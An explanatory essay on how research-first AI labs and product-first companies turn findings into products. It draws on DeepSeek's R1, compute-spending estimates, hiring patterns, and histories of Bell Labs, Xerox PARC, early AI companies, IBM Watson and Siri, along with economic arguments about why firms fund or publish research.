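# Research-first AI labs and product-first companies: how organisations decide which findings become products

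## What separates a research lab from a product company

A research-first artificial intelligence (AI) lab chooses its work mainly by scientific promise and treats products as a later result. A product-first company starts from something customers pay for and does research when the product needs it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell. A company that sells an automated assistant for customer-service desks usually starts with what those desks need, and pays to use a model that another organisation trained. Both kinds of organisation employ people who write code and run experiments, often with the same software, so someone visiting for a day might not be able to tell them apart. The difference is easier to see over a year or two, in which research results each organisation pursues and which it drops.

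### A finding, a model and a product

A finding is a research result, such as a method, a model design or a measured effect, before anyone has made it usable by customers. A model is the large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces and that turns an input into an output. A product is something customers can use, with an interface, machines to run it and usually a price. The Chinese company DeepSeek took one piece of work through all three stages.

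DeepSeek's researchers took a language model they already had and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. They found that the resulting system, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, still reasoned well through hard problems, but it was poor as a product. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the work, reports that the output was hard to read and mixed languages.

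Getting from there to a usable model, DeepSeek-R1, took several more rounds of training. The team collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and ran reinforcement learning again, this time with consistent language as one of the aims. They then used rejection sampling, generating many answers and keeping only the good ones, and trained the model on more examples, including some unrelated to reasoning so that it would also write well. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make it helpful and harmless. Most of this work went into making the finding usable rather than testing whether it was true.

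A model is useful only when it is running, so DeepSeek also had to run the one it built. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a cloud vendor's reprint of DeepSeek's own account, describes the resulting product, an online service engineered to spread work evenly among Nvidia H800 chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, makes the same distinction between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

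An organisation can stop at any of these points. It can publish a finding without training a model for release, or release a model's parameters for anyone to download (open weights) and leave others to build the service. DeepSeek did nearly everything at once, which helps make it a convenient example but is also a reason not to treat it as typical.

### Why research and customers compete for the same chips

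Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images or audio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. It needs less computation but much more human labour, and it includes DeepSeek's extra rounds of training on R1. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Inference used to need little computation compared with training, but models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering need much more per question.

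Research, training and answering customers all use the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do all three. The usual word for this shared capacity is compute. DeepSeek reported that it used all the machines in its service to answer customers during the day, then moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about half to research and development and half to inference for around one billion users. The research share had been larger in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and about $2 billion on inference. The 2024 figures rest on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September,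 so the last quarter is a projection, but they should be good enough to show the direction of the change. The amount of compute used for research still grew as its share fell, because OpenAI's total computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

"Research and development" is a loose label that covers more than training the models a company releases. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the final run produces the released version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released.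 These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins.

Much of the remainder may be preparation for a model that already has a launch date, rather than exploratory research, which has no planned product and an uncertain result. The published figures don't separate the two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how labs allocate compute, and offers a first snapshot from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Until several labs publish such data regularly, outsiders have to judge how research-minded a lab is by other signs.

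### Four signs of each type

One difference is how each judges success. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to the announcement quoted in Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*. Such a company has nothing to sell until its research works, so until then its researchers and backers have to judge success by scientific progress. A product-first company can judge it by sales and customer renewals.

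Research labs and product companies also differ in who sets the agenda. Researchers choose the problems in a purely research-first lab, while in a purely product-first company the problems come from customers through product managers. People inside notice when this changes. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile of the startup founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, quotes a former OpenAI employee on why the startup attracted recruits: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." The quote illustrates the difference clearly, but it is weak evidence because it is one unnamed person's view in a profile by an investment firm.

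From outside, the difference is easiest to see in hiring, since companies advertise jobs in public. A research-first lab looks for people who can come up with a new method and test it, while a product-first company mostly wants people who can make a known method work reliably, quickly and at a tolerable cost.

Research labs and product companies probably differ most clearly in how they treat a result that has no customer. R1-Zero had none, but DeepSeek's researchers wrote it up, including its faults, because the method interested them and other scientists. A purely product-first company would have considered the same system a failed prototype and returned to the customer's problem, unless someone had spotted a feature in it.

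### What job advertisements show

*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, January 2026), a position paper, offers modest evidence on hiring. It compares public job advertisements, careers pages and accounts of job interviews from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and arranges four common job titles on a line. Research scientists sit at one end, with new methods and publications as their main output. Research engineers come next and turn ideas into large training runs. Applied scientists adapt research to a product. Machine learning engineers, at the far end, keep models running in service and rarely publish.

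Frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models, advertise few jobs, and these tend to be in research. Product companies advertise many more, mostly in engineering. Piskala places the cloud platforms that sell access to models between the two, because they still do research but focus it on making models cheaper and easier to control.

The study also found evidence against a sharp division between research and engineering jobs. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same title, and according to its careers page, engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors. One newly hired research scientist at Meta described having essentially a software engineer's interview. Amazon expects its applied scientists to write the production code for their algorithms. A job title is therefore a weak guide to whether an employer is closer to a research lab or a product company,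 though the mix of posts is a somewhat better one.

The paper's chart of hiring by type of organisation is labelled "illustrative" and contains no counts, so the claim that labs hire few and product companies many is one author's informed impression. Careers pages are advertisements, and Piskala concedes that they can be aspirational. The paper covers only 2024 and 2025. Piskala also concludes that blurring research and engineering has proved a competitive advantage, but acknowledges not having measured outcomes across organisations, so the paper does not support that conclusion. The leaning itself is plausible because it fits the work these organisations do, and nothing in the advertisements contradicts it.

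### Five kinds of organisation

Almost nobody runs either pure type. Real organisations mix the two, and what they live on explains much of the mixture.

Non-profit institutes depend on grants and donations, so they have the least reason to look for customers. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has released language models together with their training data and code, which a company with competitors would hesitate to do. Piskala puts open-source projects and academic labs in this category and finds roughly equal numbers of research and engineering positions there, because making software that outsiders can rely on also requires engineers.

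The press uses "neolab" for a startup, usually founded by well-known researchers, that raises large sums for research before it has a product. Safe Superintelligence is about as close to the research-first type as a company with investors can get. The Sina article *当估值变成招聘工具* (新浪科技, 2026) includes a Chinese translation of an investor's survey that counts 119 neolabs, most of them without revenue. A startup whose founder left a famous lab is not necessarily a neolab. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists two startups led by former OpenAI staff. Periodic Labs, led by a researcher, applies AI to science. Worktrace AI, led by an early product manager, watches office workers to automate business tasks. Worktrace AI started from a customer's problem, so it is a product-first company by the definition used here.

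A corporate research lab is a research unit inside a company whose income comes from other activities. Microsoft has both a research lab and applied scientists on product teams. Microsoft Research hires for foundational work and often asks for a doctorate and publications, while applied scientists on the Office team, according to Piskala, have to deliver features and measure their effect in the product. Microsoft also expects people in its research lab to build prototypes and help pass on successful work. How far a lab leans towards research or products depends largely on the parent company, which can move staff or chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have wide margins because outsiders can't see how Google and Meta split their chips between the lab and everything else.

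Large AI labs that sell their models are the hardest to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic began with research and still do a great deal of it, but by revenue they are now very big product businesses. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at a rate of over $40 billion a year, and cited a report of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't specify how much research the company must do, or what kind. Google DeepMind partly fits this group too, since Google sells the Gemini models that the lab builds.

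Product-first companies, at the far end of the range, take general models and fit them to a trade such as customer support, sales or clinical paperwork. They connect the model to a client's records and tools, compare versions on live users, and watch speed and cost closely. They do research where their clients need something that general models do badly, such as speech or regulated documents, and a few end up training their own models.

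An organisation's position on this range can change. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI executives who left to start a new lab. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first five months, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. It then released Tinker, a tool that helps developers adapt models to their own tasks, and from then on had users to support.

### The decisions between an idea and a customer

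Wherever an organisation sits between research lab and product company, it makes roughly the same decisions about a piece of research, often with different people making each one. A parent company, investors, donors or existing customers decide to fund the work. Someone chooses which questions get staff and compute. If a result looks promising, a team decides whether to develop it, which for DeepSeek meant further rounds of training after R1-Zero. The organisation then decides whether to publish the finding. Finally, after testing the finished system, it decides whether to launch, limit, delay or withhold it.

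Findings don't always move in order from research to paper to product. DeepSeek released R1 and published its paper on the same day in January 2025. Research can also start from a product. Piskala describes teams in which a memory limit or an odd pattern of use, discovered only in service, starts a new line of research. A finding can also be dropped at any point. Outsiders seldom hear about dropped findings because they usually lead to neither a paper nor a product, so the cases available for study are heavily skewed towards findings that survived.

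## How earlier laboratories passed research on to products: Bell Labs, Xerox PARC, SRI and the first AI companies

Older industrial laboratories are easier to study than today's AI labs. Economists and historians have had decades to read their records and interview their staff, so they know about many of the failures as well as the successes. Bell Labs, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), SRI International and the companies that grew out of university AI labs in the 1980s all did good research, but they differed in who paid for it, who chose it and who was ready to take it over.

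### The transistor at Bell Labs

American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the US telephone network, owned Bell Labs jointly with its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, counted about 11,000 employees at the lab, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. About 85% of those professionals were developing particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. Only about 500 people did research, although Bell Labs is famous for basic science.

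Telephone customers ultimately paid for much of this. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) puts AT&T's share of the country's long-distance facilities at 98% and its share of local ones at 85%. Regulators tolerated the monopoly but limited its rate of return. Companies regulated this way can usually charge enough to cover their approved costs and earn a set profit on their investment, so AT&T could treat research as a cost of running the network.

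The transistor, a small device that amplifies an electrical signal, came out of a modest project. In the summer of 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Mervin Kelly, the director of research at Bell Labs, to bring its solid-state physicists into one group. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. Shockley wanted an amplifier, but the stated aim in the early project reports was to understand semiconductors better, and useful devices appeared only as examples of what might follow.

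Shockley's first design used an external electric field to change how many electrons could move inside a material. Experiments in 1946 and 1947 gave an effect about a thousandth of the size he had calculated, sometimes in the wrong direction. John Bardeen suggested that the electrons were getting trapped at the surface. While testing that idea, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and saw that connecting one circuit increased the current in the other. They had an amplifier, but it worked on a different principle from the one they had been trying. Explaining it gave Shockley the theory for a better design, the junction transistor, which he worked out on paper before anyone built one.

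Bell then set up a separate development group under J. A. Morton, and its metallurgists changed their priorities. Gordon Teal and J. B. Little found a way to pull single crystals from molten germanium, and W. G. Pfann invented a way to purify them. Bell did not have a reliable junction transistor until 1951. Before that, staff built every transistor by hand, and a slammed door could change its performance. Nelson reports that Bell spent more on these problems than on the original research, and most of the work on DeepSeek's R1 likewise came after the finding.

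Western Electric made equipment from Bell Labs' designs, and AT&T's operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric. A component that improved the telephone network therefore had a manufacturer and a buyer before anyone had invented it. Few research groups have had this advantage, and it probably explains as much of Bell Labs' record as the quality of its physicists.

The scientists chose their own projects, but within limits. Bell mostly determined their fields through hiring, and it employed no geneticists and few organic chemists. Managers avoided forbidding a line of work, but they eventually asked researchers who strayed far from anything useful to communications to come back or leave. Even Karl Jansky, whose work at Bell in the early 1930s started radio astronomy, had to change direction. Nelson thought that choosing projects by scientific promise made sense for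 a company with such a wide range of technology that most advances would be useful somewhere. But Nelson thought basic research often made no sense for a company with few products. Nelson also cautioned that a single case was too little for confident generalisation, and Bell was one that already had a reputation for success.

### How a court settlement spread Bell's findings

Many of the transistor's most important uses were outside telephony, in compact computers, aircraft navigation, hearing aids and portable radios. AT&T could not pursue most of them for long. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, alleging that the two had shut competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for AT&T. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement,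 which let AT&T keep Western Electric.

In exchange, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge to almost anyone who asked, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a licensee's net sales price. According to Watzinger and colleagues, about 58% of the freed patents had their main use in industries where Bell didn't sell anything.

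Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. In the first five years, citations to the Bell patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% among large, old companies. It occurred only outside the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric, so rivals lacked customers and had little use for free patents. Watzinger and colleagues reported the same split in the version they published in 2020. Patent citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them, but the comparison is fairly convincing because citations to the two groups moved together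 until 1954.

The decree made Bell Labs a large source of spillover, the benefit that other organisations get from research they did not pay for. Bell itself produced somewhat fewer follow-on inventions, and its researchers moved towards telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues argue that the decline was mild because AT&T was regulated and its income did not depend on its patents. A company that had to recover its research costs in a competitive market would probably have cut the laboratory.

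Researchers who left Bell also took the finding with them. Teal went to Texas Instruments, and Shockley started a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later linked these departures and Bell's liberal licensing directly to the growth of Silicon Valley. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, by the 1960s Bell Labs had lost its lead to the industry it had helped to start.

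### The laser printer and the Star

Xerox funded PARC from copier profits, and the way it earned them affected what happened to PARC's research. Its Model 914 copier cost about $2,000 to make, when a typical office copying machine sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how, in 1959, the small company that became Xerox began leasing the machine for $95 a month, with 2,000 copies included and a charge of four cents for each additional copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day, and revenue grew by 41% a year for a dozen years. Xerox managers so came to favour big, fast machines that the company leased, sold and serviced itself.

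Xerox's chief executive, Peter McColough, set up PARC in 1970 to take the company into computing as copier growth slowed. Its researchers had generous budgets and very few restrictions. Within about a decade they had produced the laser printer, Ethernet, which linked computers in a building, and personal computers controlled through pictures on a screen instead of typed commands.

The laser printer reached customers in 1977 and became a large and profitable business. It suited Xerox well because, like a fast copier, it produced many pages for large organisations and needed toner and regular servicing. Xerox's sales staff and accountants already understood how to make money from such a machine.

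PARC's computers fitted Xerox's business much less well. Executives resisted the more advanced designs, and Xerox did not launch its Star workstation until 1981. It cost $16,995, and a system for three users, with the network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000. Xerox sold the hardware and software only as a package, mostly through the sales force that dealt with the largest US companies. IBM launched its much cheaper personal computer the same year. Apple, whose staff had visited PARC in 1979, used a graphical interface in the Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984 for $2,495.

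The printer and the Star came from the same laboratory, with the same funding source and the same freedom for researchers. The printer went to a division that knew how to sell it, but the Star needed cheap machines, outside software and a different kind of shop, and Xerox had little experience with any of them.

### Did Xerox miss its chance?

People often say that Xerox executives failed to see what their own scientists had made at PARC. Henry Chesbrough tested a wider version of this story by tracing the researchers who left. His sample contains 35 companies formed over about 20 years from 1979. Each was a separate legal company that took at least one researcher from Xerox and used technology that a Xerox research centre had worked on for at least a year. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom believe the list is nearly complete, but it leaves out technology that went to established companies, so it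 can't settle the question of Apple and the Macintosh.

*The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) compared the spin-offs' financial performance with their ownership and management. Companies in which Xerox initially owned a larger share tended to do worse. Those with a higher proportion of venture capitalists on the board did better, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. Chesbrough blames Xerox's management practices, not its shareholding. Interviews suggested that Xerox-run companies looked for customers close to Xerox's existing business, while outside investors' companies searched more widely.

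That explanation is plausible, but the sample is only 35 companies, and investors did not choose among them at random. Venture capitalists pick companies they think will succeed, and Xerox may have ended up with larger stakes in the ones nobody else wanted. Either would produce some of the same correlation even if Xerox had managed its spin-offs well.

Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, left PARC in 1979, founded 3Com and paid Xerox $1,000 for a non-exclusive licence. Xerox agreed because it wanted its printers and workstations to connect to the minicomputers of Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading manufacturer, and an open standard would make that easier. Xerox's managers judged Ethernet by what it would do for the company's other products and seem to have given little thought to a separate networking business. In hindsight the licence looks like a very bad bargain, since by June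 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about 30% more than Xerox.

Adobe began with a similar argument. Charles Geschke and John Warnock wanted Xerox to turn PARC's language for describing printed pages into an open standard. Robert Adams, the head of the printing division, couldn't see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of argument, Geschke and Warnock left in 1983. They planned to sell complete publishing systems, including the hardware, much as Xerox would have done. Steve Jobs of Apple wanted to buy only the software. When they refused to sell it, he asked for a licence instead, and licensing became Adobe's business. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom accept that Adams may have been right about what Xerox itself could have earned.

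Metaphor, which made database software with a PARC-style interface, followed the Xerox method more closely, bundling its software with its own machines and selling both through its own sales force. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks, which sold electronic whiteboards that shared their contents between distant offices, relied on Xerox's sales staff and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

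Xerox helped Documentum, a PARC spin-off, succeed. Documentum's founders spent six months studying what large companies needed to manage documents, then discarded PARC's existing program and wrote a new one that ran on equipment customers already had. Xerox's sales force did much of the early selling. When Documentum went public in 1996, Xerox owned more than 30% of the company and made a good return.

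Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose these histories (and that of SynOptics, a networking company) to show a variety of approaches, not as a representative sample. They also warn against calling a business model good simply because the company succeeded. The valuations from June 2000 need some caution because that was only a few months after the peak of the internet boom.

On this evidence, the common story is about half right. Xerox did try to sell a personal computer, but it was too expensive and too closed. Its managers understood Ethernet and the page-description language well enough but judged them by the standards of a copier company. Xerox probably could not have built 3Com or Adobe internally, so their later value greatly overstates what it lost. A minority stake in companies run by outsiders was probably the best return it could realistically have had.

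Xerox made PARC a subsidiary with its own profit-and-loss account in 2002. According to Management Innovation eXchange, a website about management practice, PARC first planned to fund itself from patent royalties. The plan failed, largely because the market for patent licences was too unpredictable to pay for a laboratory.

### Selling AI from the university

University AI labs in the 1980s had no manufacturing arm to pass their work to, so researchers started companies. Members of the AI Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed a computer to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used, but they disagreed about how to sell it. Richard Greenblatt wanted to run the business himself and founded Lisp Machines Inc. Most of the others joined Symbolics, which Russell Noftsker, a former head of the lab, had helped to start with outside money.

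The handover from research to product at Symbolics was very short. The company had no equipment at first, so most of its employees stayed at MIT and used the lab's machines while Symbolics paid their salaries. In return, the lab could use Symbolics software internally for free. The company's first product, in 1981, was a re-engineered version of the machine its staff had already built for themselves.

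Sales grew quickly for several years, partly because other AI researchers also wanted machines built to run Lisp. But these researchers were too small a market once ordinary workstations could run Lisp well at a lower price. By 1987 Symbolics, then the biggest company devoted to AI, was in crisis. The advantage of its special hardware had shrunk faster than the company could find customers who needed it, though nobody had shown that the machines were bad.

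Software companies had similar trouble with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, built the best-known success, XCON, for Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out which components belonged in each customer's computer order, and Digital estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Digital had a costly, well-defined problem and people who would keep the rules up to date.

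Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which came out of Stanford, and Carnegie Group, which came out of Carnegie Mellon, mainly sold tools and advice to companies that wanted their own expert systems. Buyers still had to find a suitable problem, get the rules from busy specialists and maintain them. The method had worked very well for one customer but proved hard to sell as a general product, and in 1987 and 1988 the four leading US ventures in the field, these three and Inference Corporation, all lost money and cut staff.

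### Deep Blue and Watson

Unlike the university companies, IBM had a large sales force and a research division that could wait years for a result. The division produced two of the most famous demonstrations in AI. One was Deep Blue, which grew out of a chess machine that graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon before IBM hired them. In May 1997 it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Much of its strength came from hundreds of chips built only to analyse chess positions. IBM gained publicity and some experience with parallel computers, but it had no chess business that could use the machine, and retired it after the match.

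Watson looked far more commercial. IBM researchers built it to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in February 2011 it beat two of the programme's best former contestants. Businesses also want questions answered from large amounts of text, so Watson seemed close to being a product. In 2014 IBM created a Watson business unit and promised to invest $1 billion in it.

Medicine was IBM's most prominent target for Watson, and it was much harder than answering quiz questions, which are short and have one agreed answer. Cancer specialists work from incomplete notes and conflicting studies, and two good specialists may recommend different treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on an advisory system that used Watson, then shelved it before it entered routine care. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

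Deep Blue and Watson failed as products in different ways. Deep Blue solved its problem completely, but few people would pay for a solution. IBM had customers willing to pay for Watson, but sold it to them before the company had good evidence that doing well in a quiz would carry over to their work. A demonstration has to impress an audience in a fixed setting, and the things that make it impressive, such as a famous opponent and a clear score, are little evidence of how well a system will handle a hospital's records.

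### From CALO to Siri

The assistant on Apple's iPhone started as a military research project. In 2003 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) awarded $22 million to SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, for an assistant that could learn from its user, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. SRI called the project CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. Carnegie Mellon University, one of several universities that took part, describes the aim as an assistant that could anticipate what people needed, find information on the internet and take notes in meetings. The researchers used the system while they built it, which SRI's *Artificial intelligence* presents as a way to keep the work focused on real problems.

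DARPA chose the broad research question and funded the work, but it was not going to sell anything to the public. Norman Winarsky, who helped turn SRI's research into companies, says in Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) that the government is "almost never the right market" for a breakthrough it has funded. SRI therefore routinely looked for another market. Staff had to describe the need, their approach, its benefits and the competition. According to Xconomy, before a new company went to investors, its founders presented to a standing board of experienced venture capitalists, who gave advice and introductions.

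SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007, and it raised $24 million in two rounds, according to SRI's *Siri*. The company planned an app that people could ask for things by speaking to a phone, a much narrower product than CALO's office assistant. Its timing was lucky, because the iPhone appeared in 2007 and Apple's app store a year later. Winarsky gave Apple "huge credit" for opening a route to customers that mobile networks had previously controlled. Siri launched its app on 4 February 2010. By 28 April news had emerged that Apple had bought the company for an undisclosed price, according to Xconomy. Apple built Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011.

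The work that began with DARPA's award took eight years to become a standard feature of the iPhone and passed through four organisations, each with a fairly clear job. SRI's part was unusual because it had no product line to protect, and so no equivalent of Xerox's copier business to judge the research against. However, most public accounts of this history come from SRI and people who worked there, who have an interest in making the process sound orderly. CALO also led to a travel guide, a personalised news app and a calendar app, but none became nearly as well known as Siri, so even a careful search for markets didn't reliably produce a similar success.

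### Which conditions still hold

The successful transfers had a recipient that could use the result roughly as it arrived, or people willing to change it. Western Electric and Xerox's printing business already existed as recipients. Adobe, 3Com, Documentum and Siri had to find theirs, and the founders of at least the first three sold something different from what they or their old laboratory had planned. In nearly every case, some of the researchers moved with the finding, because much of what they knew was not in any paper or patent.

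Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and SRI also had long-term funding, from telephone bills, copier leases and DARPA respectively. The risk is that a funder that can wait for results often has an established business, and its managers tend to prefer findings that help that business. AI researchers inside large technology companies face much the same pressure today.

The protection from competition that Bell and Xerox had is mostly gone. AT&T had a legal monopoly and owned its equipment manufacturer. Xerox had patents on plain-paper copying until the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, forced it to license them. Kodak and IBM then competed with it at the high end of the market, and Japanese companies at the low end. Google's advertising income is the nearest modern equivalent, but Google competes in AI with several companies that also spend billions on research.

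Chesbrough (2020) argues in *Open Innovation* that cost, time and the concentration of risk have made it harder for one company to take a discovery from laboratory to market. Chesbrough's own work on Xerox contradicts the article's claim that Bell Labs, IBM Research and PARC sold each of their breakthroughs through their parents' own businesses. The point about time is stronger. Bell needed about three years to get from its first working transistor to a dependable junction transistor, and PARC was seven years old before its research produced a commercial success. By contrast, DeepSeek's competitors had R1 and its method from the day of its release.

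## Why companies pay for research, and why they publish or hide it

Companies sometimes pay for research their competitors can use, as DeepSeek did with R1. In 1959 Richard Nelson, who later wrote the study of the transistor, argued that private companies do less basic research than society would want because so much of the benefit goes to others. Arrow generalised this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

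### Why companies may do too little research

Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. It may be expensive to produce, but copying it costs almost nothing. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. A company can keep a finding secret and use it in a product, but the product usually reveals some of it, and employees take more of it with them when they change jobs, as Shockley and Teal did when they left Bell. Patents help only partly. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who then tests related metals is using that discovery and in principle owes something for it, but a patent system that tried to charge for every such use would be impossibly complicated.

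Appropriability is economists' term for the share of a finding's value that the organisation paying for it can keep. Suppose a project costs 100 and creates 400 of value for society as a whole, including the company that funds it. The company breaks even if it keeps 25% of that value. If it can keep only 20%, it gets back 80 and loses 20, so it is better off not funding the project, even though society would gain 300 overall.

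Research can also fail. If the same project has an even chance of producing nothing, its expected value is 200, and the company has to keep half. Nobody can sell the company full insurance against failure, because a company that gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Arrow thought the best a private economy could do was to have large corporations run many projects, each small compared with the corporation's income, so that the successes pay for the failures. Bell Labs fits that description. A neolab betting on one approach can't spread its risk this way, although its investors can by funding several approaches.

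Arrow argued that companies underinvest most in basic research. Its results mainly help people do more research, so they are hard to charge for, and a company may make money from them only if it keeps others from using them. But that slows down everyone who might have built on the work. Arrow concluded that governments or other non-profit bodies would need to pay for much of it.

Arrow also doubted that a monopoly has the strongest incentive to invent. In his model, an invention cuts the cost of making a product. If the cut is large enough, an outsider who licenses the invention to a competitive industry can collect the full monopoly profit it makes possible, P′. A monopolist already earns a profit, P, so it gains only P′ − P. If the old profit is 60 and the new one is 100, the outsider would gain 100 and the monopolist 40. The comparison assumes that the outsider can collect the royalties,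 which is difficult in research, and Arrow accepted that a monopoly may keep more of an invention's value. Even so, his argument is a good reason to expect a company to be less enthusiastic about a finding that would replace its best product.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, kept most of his 1959 argument but revised parts of it. He had assumed that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses, but studying the transistor changed his mind. Researchers in many fields, including computer science, seek deep understanding because they have practical problems to solve. He had also wrongly assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research. And he thought that he and Arrow had oversimplified uncertainty, since people often can't imagine the path research will take, let alone give it a probability. The "even chance"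 in the example above is a simplification, because no real research director knows the odds that precisely.

### What research brings besides the finding

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) explains why a company can't easily leave research to others and copy the results. It defines absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the company's people already know, and doing research is one of the main ways they learn it.

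Research therefore produces new findings and also makes the company better at using everyone else's. This second benefit is greatest where learning is hard, such as when each result builds on earlier ones or the field moves quickly. Both are true of AI. R1's method was public, but a company needed people who had already trained large models to make much use of it. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a company has more reason to do its own research when competitors let a lot of useful knowledge escape, because otherwise it can't use that knowledge. If this effect is strong enough, spillovers increase research spending, the opposite of what Nelson and Arrow expected.

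To test the idea, they combined a survey of research managers with data on spending by 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing companies between 1975 and 1977. They concluded that spending responded to how hard it was to learn. But they had no direct measure of difficulty, so they assumed that learning was harder in industries that relied more on basic science than on applied science. I would not use the study to estimate the size of the effect in AI, but I find the mechanism plausible.

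Cohen and Levinthal also pointed out that a company needs some absorptive capacity to see that it ought to have more, so one that leaves a field early may not notice what it is missing. A product-first company that relies on other organisations' models runs this risk if it employs nobody who can judge a new method.

Research can also help a company to hire scientists who want to do it, and to impress investors, customers and regulators. On the other side, rivals may use a finding to take sales from the company that paid for it, which is worse than merely benefiting for free. With these added, the break-even condition becomes:

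**share to keep = (cost − side benefits + harm from rivals) ÷ total value**

In the earlier example, suppose that better use of outside work is worth 15 to the company and easier recruitment is worth 10. The finding then has to bring in only 75, and the break-even share falls from 25% to 18.75%. If rivals also use the result to take away 30 of the company's existing profit, the finding has to bring in 105, and the break-even share rises to 26.25%. Whether the project is worth doing can therefore depend on effects that research budgets leave out.

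### The decline of science in large companies

In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) used company data from the 1920s and 1930s and found that American businesses took up research because their inventions increasingly relied on science that the country's universities couldn't supply. The companies most likely to do so were large, technically advanced and in industries with few competitors.

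Large American companies later retreated from scientific research. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) combined these companies' financial records with their publications, patents and acquisitions from 1980 to 2006. Over that period, company scientists published less in a range of industries, and the paper could attribute less of a company's value to scientific research but about as much to patents. Arora and colleagues thought it unlikely that companies were mainly doing the same research and publishing less of it. Science remained important for corporate inventions. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and to companies working in fewer lines of business. The second link fits Nelson's view that breadth made basic research worthwhile at Bell Labs.

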